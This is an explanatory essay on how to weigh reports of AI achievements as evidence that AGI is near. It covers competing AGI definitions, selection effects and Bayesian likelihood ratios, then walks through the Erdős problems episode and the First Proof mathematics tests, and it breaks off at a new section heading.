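# Do AI achievements and productivity gains show that AGI is near? How to weigh the reports

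## What a claim that AGI is near asserts, and how one achievement can bear on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, rather than one built for a single job such as playing chess. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and that Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, proposed it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Several AI companies now name AGI as their goal, but nobody has settled what would count as reaching it. This matters when somebody claims that AGI must be close because a model has solved a famous problem or made programmers several times faster.

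A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which compares AI systems with people, tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how each game works and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, pointed to the result and told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes both remarks. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI.

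### Four claims in one report

A report of this kind can carry four different claims:

1. The model did this.
2. The model does this sort of thing reliably.
3. Models are improving quickly.
4. AGI is near.

The claim that Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 is about as secure as such claims get, because an outside body, ARC Prize, ran the test. But the score depended on the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and keeps its notes. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. It scored 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000, in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Researchers call the whole package of prompts, tools, computing budget and human guidance behind a result its elicitation, and here a change of elicitation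 alone raised the score by about 37 points.

Repeated attempts are needed to show that a system is reliable. Astra's score covers many games, so it supports a claim of reliability, at least for games of this type and with the right set-up. In the standard harness, the score fell to 17.5% when ARC Prize set the model's reasoning effort to low. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can produce wildly different results when given the same complex task several times. A single proof or program, however impressive, therefore doesn't show whether the system is reliable.

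Showing that models are improving quickly requires scores from several models released at different times. ARC-AGI-3 has such scores, and they rose sharply. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 all above 97%. But ARC Prize began reporting the second harness only with Astra, so the fair comparison for the spring scores is probably 62.7%. Only the strongest few models made the jump, since smaller models released that autumn still scored near zero (Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%). Once models reach 100%, the test cannot measure further progress.

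The claim that AGI is near needs everything above, plus a definition of AGI and some reason to think that the remaining distance is short. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman and Huang gave no definition, test or threshold. It also warns against pooling the best achievements of several systems, because nobody has built a single system that can do all of them. For example, in the same days OpenAI disclosed a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which readers could easily credit to Astra, but a different and more capable internal model had found it.

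### Rival definitions of AGI

Some definitions of AGI are based on the breadth of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its ten categories of ability, which include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human intelligence behind most modern clinical IQ tests. Each category is worth 10 points, and AGI requires all 100. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something today and still know it next week. GPT-5 is now old and its total is no guide to current models, but the scoring rules still determine which new achievements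 can count.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the equal weights are a choice and that the total can mislead. They compare a system that scores 90 points but has no lasting memory to a person with amnesia, and therefore recommend publishing the whole profile. Such profiles are often called jagged because a model exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easier. If AGI is defined by breadth, these gaps are enough to rule a system out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes settling the definition of AGI before judging any claim about it, applies this test to the models of 2024 and 2025 and concludes that they are not AGI because of their gaps.

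Google DeepMind's version, by Burnell and colleagues, also has ten headings, but some of them differ, and they include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Burnell and colleagues propose giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculating what percentage of those adults the system beats under each heading. Good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so a good part of the distance to AGI under this definition is currently unmeasured.

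An earlier DeepMind framework, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), treated AGI as a matter of degree. It separated performance, meaning how well a system does something, from generality, meaning how many things it can do. The lowest level, "Emerging", is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, was a narrow Virtuoso, while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

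A system's performance and its generality can vary independently. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article by Musser, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, concludes that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. On that view, AGI is already several years old, so no achievement of 2026 could bring it nearer.

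OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, though its definition sounds more concrete than a list of mental faculties. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Hendrycks and colleagues object to any measure based on money, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less stress on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines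 its mission* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Finally, people who say that AGI is near sometimes mean that AI will soon do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out the whole AI research and development cycle and produce markedly more advanced successors with no human input. They define it separately from AGI and allow that it could come earlier or later. Such a system could in principle still fail half the items on an IQ test. It gets attention because each generation would build the next, so progress might no longer depend on human researchers.

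How much one achievement shows about AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. In November 2026 AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. (Every step of such a proof is written in a formal language so that a program can verify it.) VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) put the proof first in a list of results from ten days of that month and concluded that a "threshold has clearly been crossed". To weigh that conclusion, a reader needs to know which threshold is meant.

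| Meaning of AGI | What the Riemann proof adds |
|---|---|
| Breadth of abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing to the score. The mathematics items stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks. |
| Performance and generality, as in Morris and colleagues | Strong evidence of very high performance in one field, and almost none of generality. |
| Most economically valuable work, as in the charter of OpenAI | Little. Proving theorems is a tiny part of paid work. |
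| Automated AI research | Something, since AI research needs mathematics and long reasoning. It also needs experiments and a choice of what to try, and in November people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. |

Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman thought Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and moving through spreadsheets, might mark the start of the AGI era. Under the charter's definition, this ability is a stronger candidate than the Riemann hypothesis because so much paid work consists of forms and spreadsheets. It may also be a stronger candidate under the breadth definition, under which GPT-5 had scored zero for both visual reasoning and handling a mouse pointer.

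### Anecdotes, existence proofs, rates and trends

Suppose a mathematician posts that a model proved a difficult lemma overnight. That is an anecdote, a report of one result, shared because it was striking, without a count of the attempts. If somebody checks the proof and finds it correct, the anecdote becomes an existence proof, a single verified success. It shows that a model can produce such a result, but not how often or at what cost.

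To find out how reliably a model proves lemmas, somebody has to fix a list of, say, 200 in advance, give the model all of them, and report the share it proves. Repeating the test on last year's model and next year's, with the same list, tools and budget, shows the trend. A verified success supports the claim that the model did this, a success rate supports a claim about reliability, and a trend supports a claim of quick improvement. A claim about AGI also needs a definition of AGI and an argument that connects the lemmas to it.

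Most of what the public hears about AI is anecdotal, and it has been selected several times. A mathematician tries a model on a dozen questions and posts the one that worked. The company picks the best posts for its announcement, journalists pick the best items from the announcement, and readers share the most surprising article. Even if everyone is honest, the examples that reach the public are a poor guide to the typical attempt. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes are more likely than others to reach an audience. It can also make AI look worse than it is, as when people share a collection of a chatbot's silliest mistakes.

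*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) applies this to science done with language models. Mossel argues that nobody can evaluate a claim that a model made research more efficient without access to all the attempts, because researchers seldom publish their failures. Mossel also asks what the same people would have achieved with the same resources and no AI. This is one form of control comparison, and it can make a correct result less impressive. For example, DeepMind's AlphaTensor system found new methods of multiplying matrices in 2022, but Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer later showed that standard search methods could find some of them too.

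Mossel proposes a strict remedy in which scientists would need the training code, the searchable training data, the model itself and the full transcript of prompts and answers before accepting that an AI system made a discovery. No major commercial model meets the requirement for data. But the evidence needed depends on the claim. A reader who wants to know whether a computer-checked proof is correct needs only the proof and the checker. The transcript matters for judging how much of the work the model did, and the record of failures matters for judging how good the model is in general.

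### How far a report should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on the strength of a piece of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence does not help determine whether the hypothesis is true, however exciting it may be.

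Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI, under some stated definition, will arrive within five years. A company then announces that its model has solved a well-known research problem. Suppose such an announcement had a 90% chance of appearing this year if AGI is that close, and a 60% chance if it is not, since models could be very good at research problems and still lack many other abilities. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The reader's initial probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27%.

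So the reader should raise their probability that AGI is near by seven points. The inputs are invented, and someone else could defend a ratio of 1.2 or 3. The exercise makes the reader estimate something the headline leaves out, which is how likely the same headline would have been if AGI were far off. Selection effects can raise that likelihood. If companies try their models on thousands of problems and announce whatever works, some striking announcement is almost certain whether AGI is near or far off, and the ratio falls towards 1.

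With the same figures, if no announcement had come, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the reader should have lowered the estimate from 20% to about 6%. Someone who raises the estimate after every success should also lower it after a year without one.

Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each report is correct only if the reports are independent. Three independent reports would raise a probability of 20% to about 46%. But three announcements from one company in one month, all based on one new model, are close to a single piece of evidence, because once the first is known, the other two are much less surprising whether or not AGI is near.

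### What "it solved one" leaves open

A second calculation shows how much the denominator matters. Let p be the chance that a model solves any one problem from a large pool, and let N be the number of problems it tries. The chance that it fails at a given problem is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at all of them is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

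1 − (1 − p)^N

The table compares a weak model, which solves one problem in a thousand (p = 0.1%), with a model ten times better (p = 1%). The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report "it solved at least one" is for the better model than for the weak one.

| Problems tried (N) | Chance of at least one success, p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success, p = 1% | Likelihood ratio |
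|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.996% | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 98.2% | practically 100% | 1.02 |

With a single attempt, a success is good evidence that the model is the better of the two. With 4,000 attempts, about the number behind one real OpenAI release in 2026, the report that "it solved an open problem" is almost no help in telling the two models apart, because either would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. A reader who doesn't know N can't tell which row applies.

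The full counts make it easy to tell the two models apart. Out of 4,000 problems, the weak model should solve about 4 and the better one about 40. If the company reports exactly 40 successes, the odds favour the higher rate by more than a trillion trillion to one, and if it reports 4, they favour the lower rate by roughly 500 billion to one. Another reason to want the list of failures is that real problems differ in difficulty, so no single p describes them all, and the ones solved first are presumably the easier ones.

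One genuine success refutes a success rate of exactly zero, because if p were zero, the chance of a success would be zero for every N. An existence proof shows only that p is above zero, but that can matter a great deal when serious people had believed it was zero. For the success to be genuine, the answer has to be right, and it has to come from the model rather than from its human helper or a forgotten paper in its training data.

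### When one case is strong evidence

A single case therefore weighs heavily when someone held a theory that made it unlikely. Suppose a result has a 2% chance under one theory and a 60% chance under a rival. The likelihood ratio is 30, so a reader who had put the rival at 20% should now put it at 88%. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the result carries more weight only because the first theory made it so unlikely.

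One example is a failed prediction that ARC Prize openly reported. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its staff expected that the number of actions needed to learn a game would still distinguish people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game might have to explore it for much longer than a person would. They tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the more favourable harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result nearly refuted the hypothesis that AI systems need far more experience than people to learn a small new game, but it only modestly supported the hypothesis that AGI is near, because the games are small, closed environments with fixed rules.

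The Riemann proof bears similarly on the view that language models only retrieve what others have written, one of the two accounts that Mossel contrasts. In its strict form, that view rules out a correct proof of something nobody had proved. Mossel could answer that the training data are closed to inspection, so an obscure source is always possible. That is a fair answer for a lemma in a minor journal, but it is hard to believe for the most closely watched conjecture in mathematics. A looser version of the view, that models recombine known techniques under human direction, is compatible with the proof, but it also gave no grounds for predicting that models would not produce one.

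Failures can have the same force. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, predicted in Information Age that people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If AGI means matching all human cognitive abilities, one such failure is enough to show that Astra is not AGI, whatever it has proved, provided the failure is repeatable and testers made a reasonable effort to get Astra to succeed. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only the ability to do most economically valuable work, the same failure would hardly matter.

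## The October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and letters, some with cash prizes. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved". In October 2025, OpenAI wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, because of a misreading of the word "open" on that site.

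It started when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT problem 339 as a routine check of the literature. "It just told me there was a reference", Sawhney told Scientific American. On the weekend of October 11, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted about the find and called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search". Bubeck put the word "solved" in quotation marks because the model had solved the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes this post and those that followed.

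Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then put thousands of queries to GPT-5. Sellke reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, reported this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had all been open for decades.

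Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a paper with a solution, and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked OpenAI with a joke. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts.

The word "found" caused the trouble because it can mean either locating an existing proof or working out a new one. Sellke wrote "listed as open", which described the problems' status on a website, so a careful reader could still take "found" to mean located. Weil's "unsolved" ruled out that reading, since an unsolved problem has no existing solution to locate. The Decoder also faulted Bubeck for writing "found solutions" while knowing what GPT-5 had contributed.

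Ten new proofs would have been startling in October 2025. Even a month later, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had been using GPT-5 for research, wrote that models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. After Bloom's correction, the report was evidence only that GPT-5 was very good at finding papers. A withdrawn claim should leave readers with the views they held before they heard it. It is some evidence of how carefully a company checks its announcements, but very little evidence of what its next model will be able to prove. Some critics therefore read too much into the correction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier".

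### What GPT-5 had found

Sawhney and Sellke described their method in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). For every problem marked open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot, with no hints about the particular problem, and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the label. The chapter lists ten full solutions, ten partial results and one corrected misprint, which was presumably the eleventh item of "progress" in Sellke's post. The site still had 685 open problems at the end of October, so the search covered about 700. The number of solutions found depends on how many lost solutions existed as well as on how good GPT-5 was at finding them.

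Some of these papers were hard to find. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. The solution to problem 515 was a special case of a theorem in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem and used different vocabulary. Problem 1043 was solved in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which relied on an earlier paper in German that GPT-5 translated and explained.

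For problem 750, GPT-5 also added a small step of its own. Erdős had asked for a certain kind of network in which every piece contains a large set of points with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found instead guaranteed that a large part of each piece splits into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 obtained the set Erdős wanted by taking the larger group. This step is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have supplied it.

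The literature search was useful. As a graduate student, Sawhney had spent time on problem 490 before discovering that somebody had already solved it, in a paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem. The Decoder reported that Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw literature search and similar chores as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Bubeck made the same case in a long follow-up post, which Marcus quotes in *Erdosgate*, and wrote that the excitement was never about "AIs discovering new results on their own".

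The November chapter did report one contribution of that more ambitious kind. GPT-5 produced a new idea for problem 848, which Sawhney and Sellke combined with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site to settle the problem.

### Tao's record of AI contributions

Interest in the site grew quickly after October, and Tao started a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each problem. Scientific American, drawing on the wiki, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column by mid-February 2026. In most of these cases, according to the magazine's breakdown, which Human Progress reprinted, the tools helped by searching the literature. In many others, models pieced together existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two, a model wrote an original proof with little human input.

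For comparison, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts 111 problems that went from open to solved in the twenty months before September 2025, so the rate had roughly quadrupled. Part of the increase probably came from people, because Bloom had added a comment section in August 2025 and a lively community had formed around it.

Later claims by two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, show how hard it could be to tell a new solution from one already published. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that a model had solved problem 333 entirely by itself, which would have been a first. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By January 4, Barreto and Price had a proof of problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier proof of that problem. Tao called it a milestone,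 though people found similar results with similar proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

The most informative count from this period comes from Google DeepMind. In one week of December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open, and they reported the outcome for each in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

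| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed as possibly right | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 4 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were worthless because they relied on a loose or mistaken wording of the problem. In five of the remaining 13, Aletheia pointed to a published solution. In four more, it worked out a solution that people later found in print. That left four, two of which solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of student exercises. They made a mild exception for problem 1051, whose solution later grew into a paper with human co-authors.

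The table gives a reader in early 2026 a base rate of about 4 in 13, or 31%, for the chance that a model's answer to an "open" Erdős problem was new, even when it was correct and answered the intended question. This figure reflects a selection effect, because models mostly solved easy problems, and those were the most likely to have a forgotten solution or an answer in a passing remark. Feng and colleagues concluded that the solved problems had stayed open mostly because they were obscure rather than difficult.

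The figure went out of date within months. GPT-5.4 solved problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, by a route that human mathematicians had not taken. According to Physics World, the argument took less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University thought it worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for God's imagined collection of perfect proofs. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's most famous. The results so far fall into four kinds:

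| Kind of result | Example | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Literature find | Problem 1043 | It located a side comment in a 1961 paper. |
| Rediscovery | Problem 397 | It produced a simple counterexample, but the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. |
| Recombination | Problem 728 | It wrote a proof nobody had published, close to earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. |
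| New argument | Problem 1196 | It took an approach that people working on the problem had missed. |

Later totals are easy to misread. Bloom's site listed about 420 solved problems at the end of October 2025 and 565 in early August 2026, when 652 were open. But the list had also grown by more than 100 problems, and people had solved some of them without AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that Tao's wiki stopped at June 30, 2026. The wiki's tables can list the same problem more than once, so counting rows can overstate the number of problems.

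Even computer-checked results can amount to less than announced. A second DeepMind team, quoted in Quanta Magazine, announced in May that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine were formal statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which the agent had settled beyond dispute.

Between October and May, the best examples went from finding old papers to producing original proofs that experts admired. This is good evidence of rapid improvement, although nobody ran the same test in both months and far more people were trying by the spring. It doesn't show how many of the new proofs mattered to mathematicians. Bloom roughly estimated in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that by August AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of real difficulty and importance.

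### How to tell whether a result is new

Searching the literature is the obvious way to check whether a solution is new, but Feng and colleagues found it the longest and most laborious part of their project, harder than checking the proofs. At one point they counted nine new solutions. The count fell as they searched further, again when they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after publication. Each time, it fell because someone found earlier work, not because of a mistake in the mathematics.

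Models can help with the search. Sawhney and Sellke suggest that when a good model looks for a solution and finds nothing, the failure is a "soft certificate" that the literature has none. But their own October search covered every problem then marked open, presumably including 333, and still missed the 1977 paper that Aletheia found in December.

A model can also reproduce a proof without identifying its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave them an elegant proof of half the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the full result almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was exactly Alon's. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new session,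 it named the paper. After getting a proof from a model, it is therefore worth asking for the source in a new session, which takes little time.

Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to check that its rediscoveries had not come straight from the published solutions. But the logs cover only the model's work on the problem, and it might have absorbed the idea in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Checking the proof by computer doesn't rule this out, because it tests only whether the proof is correct.

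The argument itself is better evidence. If a model's proof differs from every published approach, as with problem 1196, it is less likely to be a copy. Copying is also less likely if the problem is well studied. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and their solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. A few, including the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of numerous papers. As with the Riemann hypothesis, a published solution to one of these famous problems is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

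A proof can be new in the sense that it is the first of its statement and still contain no new idea, as with problem 728. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had overlooked, and that experts may need time to tell such a tweak from a new idea.

### The refutability objections

In January 2026, Mossel made a general argument from such worries in the first version of the paper discussed earlier, then titled *The Refutability Gap*. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if evidence could refute it. Mossel argues that claims of AI discovery fail this test because outsiders can't access the evidence that might refute them.

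One objection to claims of novelty is that the training data is closed, so outsiders can't search it for an existing solution. Even with access, they could miss one written in another language or in different terms. Mossel also describes how a false claim of novelty arises. The model seldom calls the result its own discovery. It reports that it searched and found no earlier solution, and the user then declares the result new. Guruswami and Gopalan had a similar experience.

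Mossel also objects that companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Missing transcripts can also hide human help. Even a published transcript may be incomplete, because many chatbots carry notes from one conversation to the next. The help can be as subtle as the wording of a prompt. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem seem easier than it was.

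Reporting has improved most in the release of transcripts. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* complained that OpenAI's November 2025 paper lacked the detail needed to repeat the experiments. Feng and colleagues promised to release Aletheia's unedited answers, including wrong turns. The research group Epoch AI now tests models on Erdős problems with no human guidance, and its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) links to full transcripts of some of the successful attempts. Sometimes a human's limits also help show what the AI contributed. Price, a co-author of the paper on problem 1196, admits to not knowing enough mathematics to check the models' solutions, and so is unlikely to have supplied the key ideas. AI companies have been slower to share their methods. Epoch AI wrote that, as of September 2026, they had produced the most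 impressive results but disclosed little about how they got them.

The objection about changing models matters less for proofs than for most science, since checking a proof doesn't require the model. Rerunning the experiment matters for claims about how capable the model is, and whether others can do so depends on who ran it. Epoch AI has published its code and its budget, so others can repeat its tests as long as a company keeps the same model available. Outsiders can't repeat tests of a model that was never released. Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues, a later team that includes Sawhney and Sellke, published five proofs on questions posed by Erdős and credited each one to "an internal model at OpenAI".

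The training data is still closed, so the best substitute so far for inspecting it is to compare dates. Adamczewski and Bloom chose only problems that were open in August 2026. The models Epoch AI had tested on them by late October had published knowledge cutoffs no later than June, before any known solution to these problems appeared. The models therefore could not have memorised the known solutions, but they could have absorbed an earlier published solution that everyone had overlooked. Bloom's preference for heavily studied problems makes this less likely.

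Dates don't show how much of a new proof comes from other people's ideas. Much of the work on Erdős problems falls between the reasoning and the plagiarism that Mossel contrasts. The proof of problem 728, for example, applies known methods to a question nobody had answered. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that recombining known methods can be legitimate research, and human mathematicians publish a good deal of work like this. But human authors are expected to cite the earlier work, and GPT-5 gave Guruswami and Gopalan no citation until they asked for one.

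## Tests whose problems were fixed in advance

Most people who have heard of the unit distance conjecture heard of it because a model had just solved it. In a fixed test, organisers choose the problems before anyone knows which ones a model can solve, then report the outcome for all of them, including the failures. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) sets out a template for claims about AI in mathematics, with blanks for the tools, expense, human supervision, tasks, success rate and quality of the answers. A well-run fixed test can fill in all of these, while a headline about a solved problem usually gives only the tool and the task.

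Fixing the list also lets people judge how hard the problems are before they know the result. Once a model has solved a problem, sceptics may decide that it was easy all along, and enthusiasts that it was one of the great questions of its field. Hindsight can't influence an estimate that the problem's author wrote down beforehand.

### First Proof

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and invited anyone to answer them with AI. They already knew the answers but had never shared the questions before, and they kept the answers encrypted until the test was over (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question was a lemma, a minor theorem that leads up to a larger result, with a proof of at most five pages.

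The organisers released the solutions on February 14. They had also tried public models themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models gave a confident proof of every lemma, but only the ninth and tenth proofs were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of a proof of the first had been on its author's website, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

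The entrants included companies, academics and amateurs. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported AI solutions to two problems, subject to an audit. OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training, and at first thought six of its ten proofs were probably right. Mathematicians then found fault with the second proof. By February 20, OpenAI considered five likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

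OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems in the February round, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But nobody graded the entries formally, and the organisers found some proofs nearly impossible to check. The round fixed the number of problems, but the number of attempts and the amount of human help are unknown. The result therefore shows that at least one AI system could solve each of six lemmas, but it is a poor measure of any one model.

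The organisers ran the whole second round themselves in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt per problem, and three academic harnesses that called public models many times. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. About 30 specialists then graded 39 anonymous solutions, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

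ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave passing answers to five problems. ProofCouncil, a harness that a team from Zurich and Aarhus built mainly on the same model, gave six and might well have given a seventh if a technical fault had not stopped it from answering. The Princeton system gave one. The referees often found that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail but the hardest step too briefly.

These scores are now out of date. In the third round, in October, GPT-6 Astra working by itself solved seven of ten new problems, and ProofCouncil, now built partly on Astra, solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) also tested a system based on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and all of that system's answers contained major errors.

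| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Public models without a harness | 2 of 10, in the organisers' own trial | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Best harness | No controlled result | 6 of 10, or 7 with the missing answer | 9 of 10 |
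| Solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

OpenAI's model cost $117 to run in June and $36 in October, while ProofCouncil's cost fell from about $3,200 to $1,888. Not all of Astra's seven correct answers were fit to publish, because the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

Each round had only ten problems, and they were different each time. OpenAI's models solved five in June and seven in October. If chance alone had decided which 12 of the 20 problems they solved, seven or more would have been from October about a third of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement. The rise from two in February to seven in October is stronger evidence, because the same calculation gives only about 3.5%. The permitted proofs also grew longer, which makes it less likely that the problems became easier.

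### What the contributors had predicted

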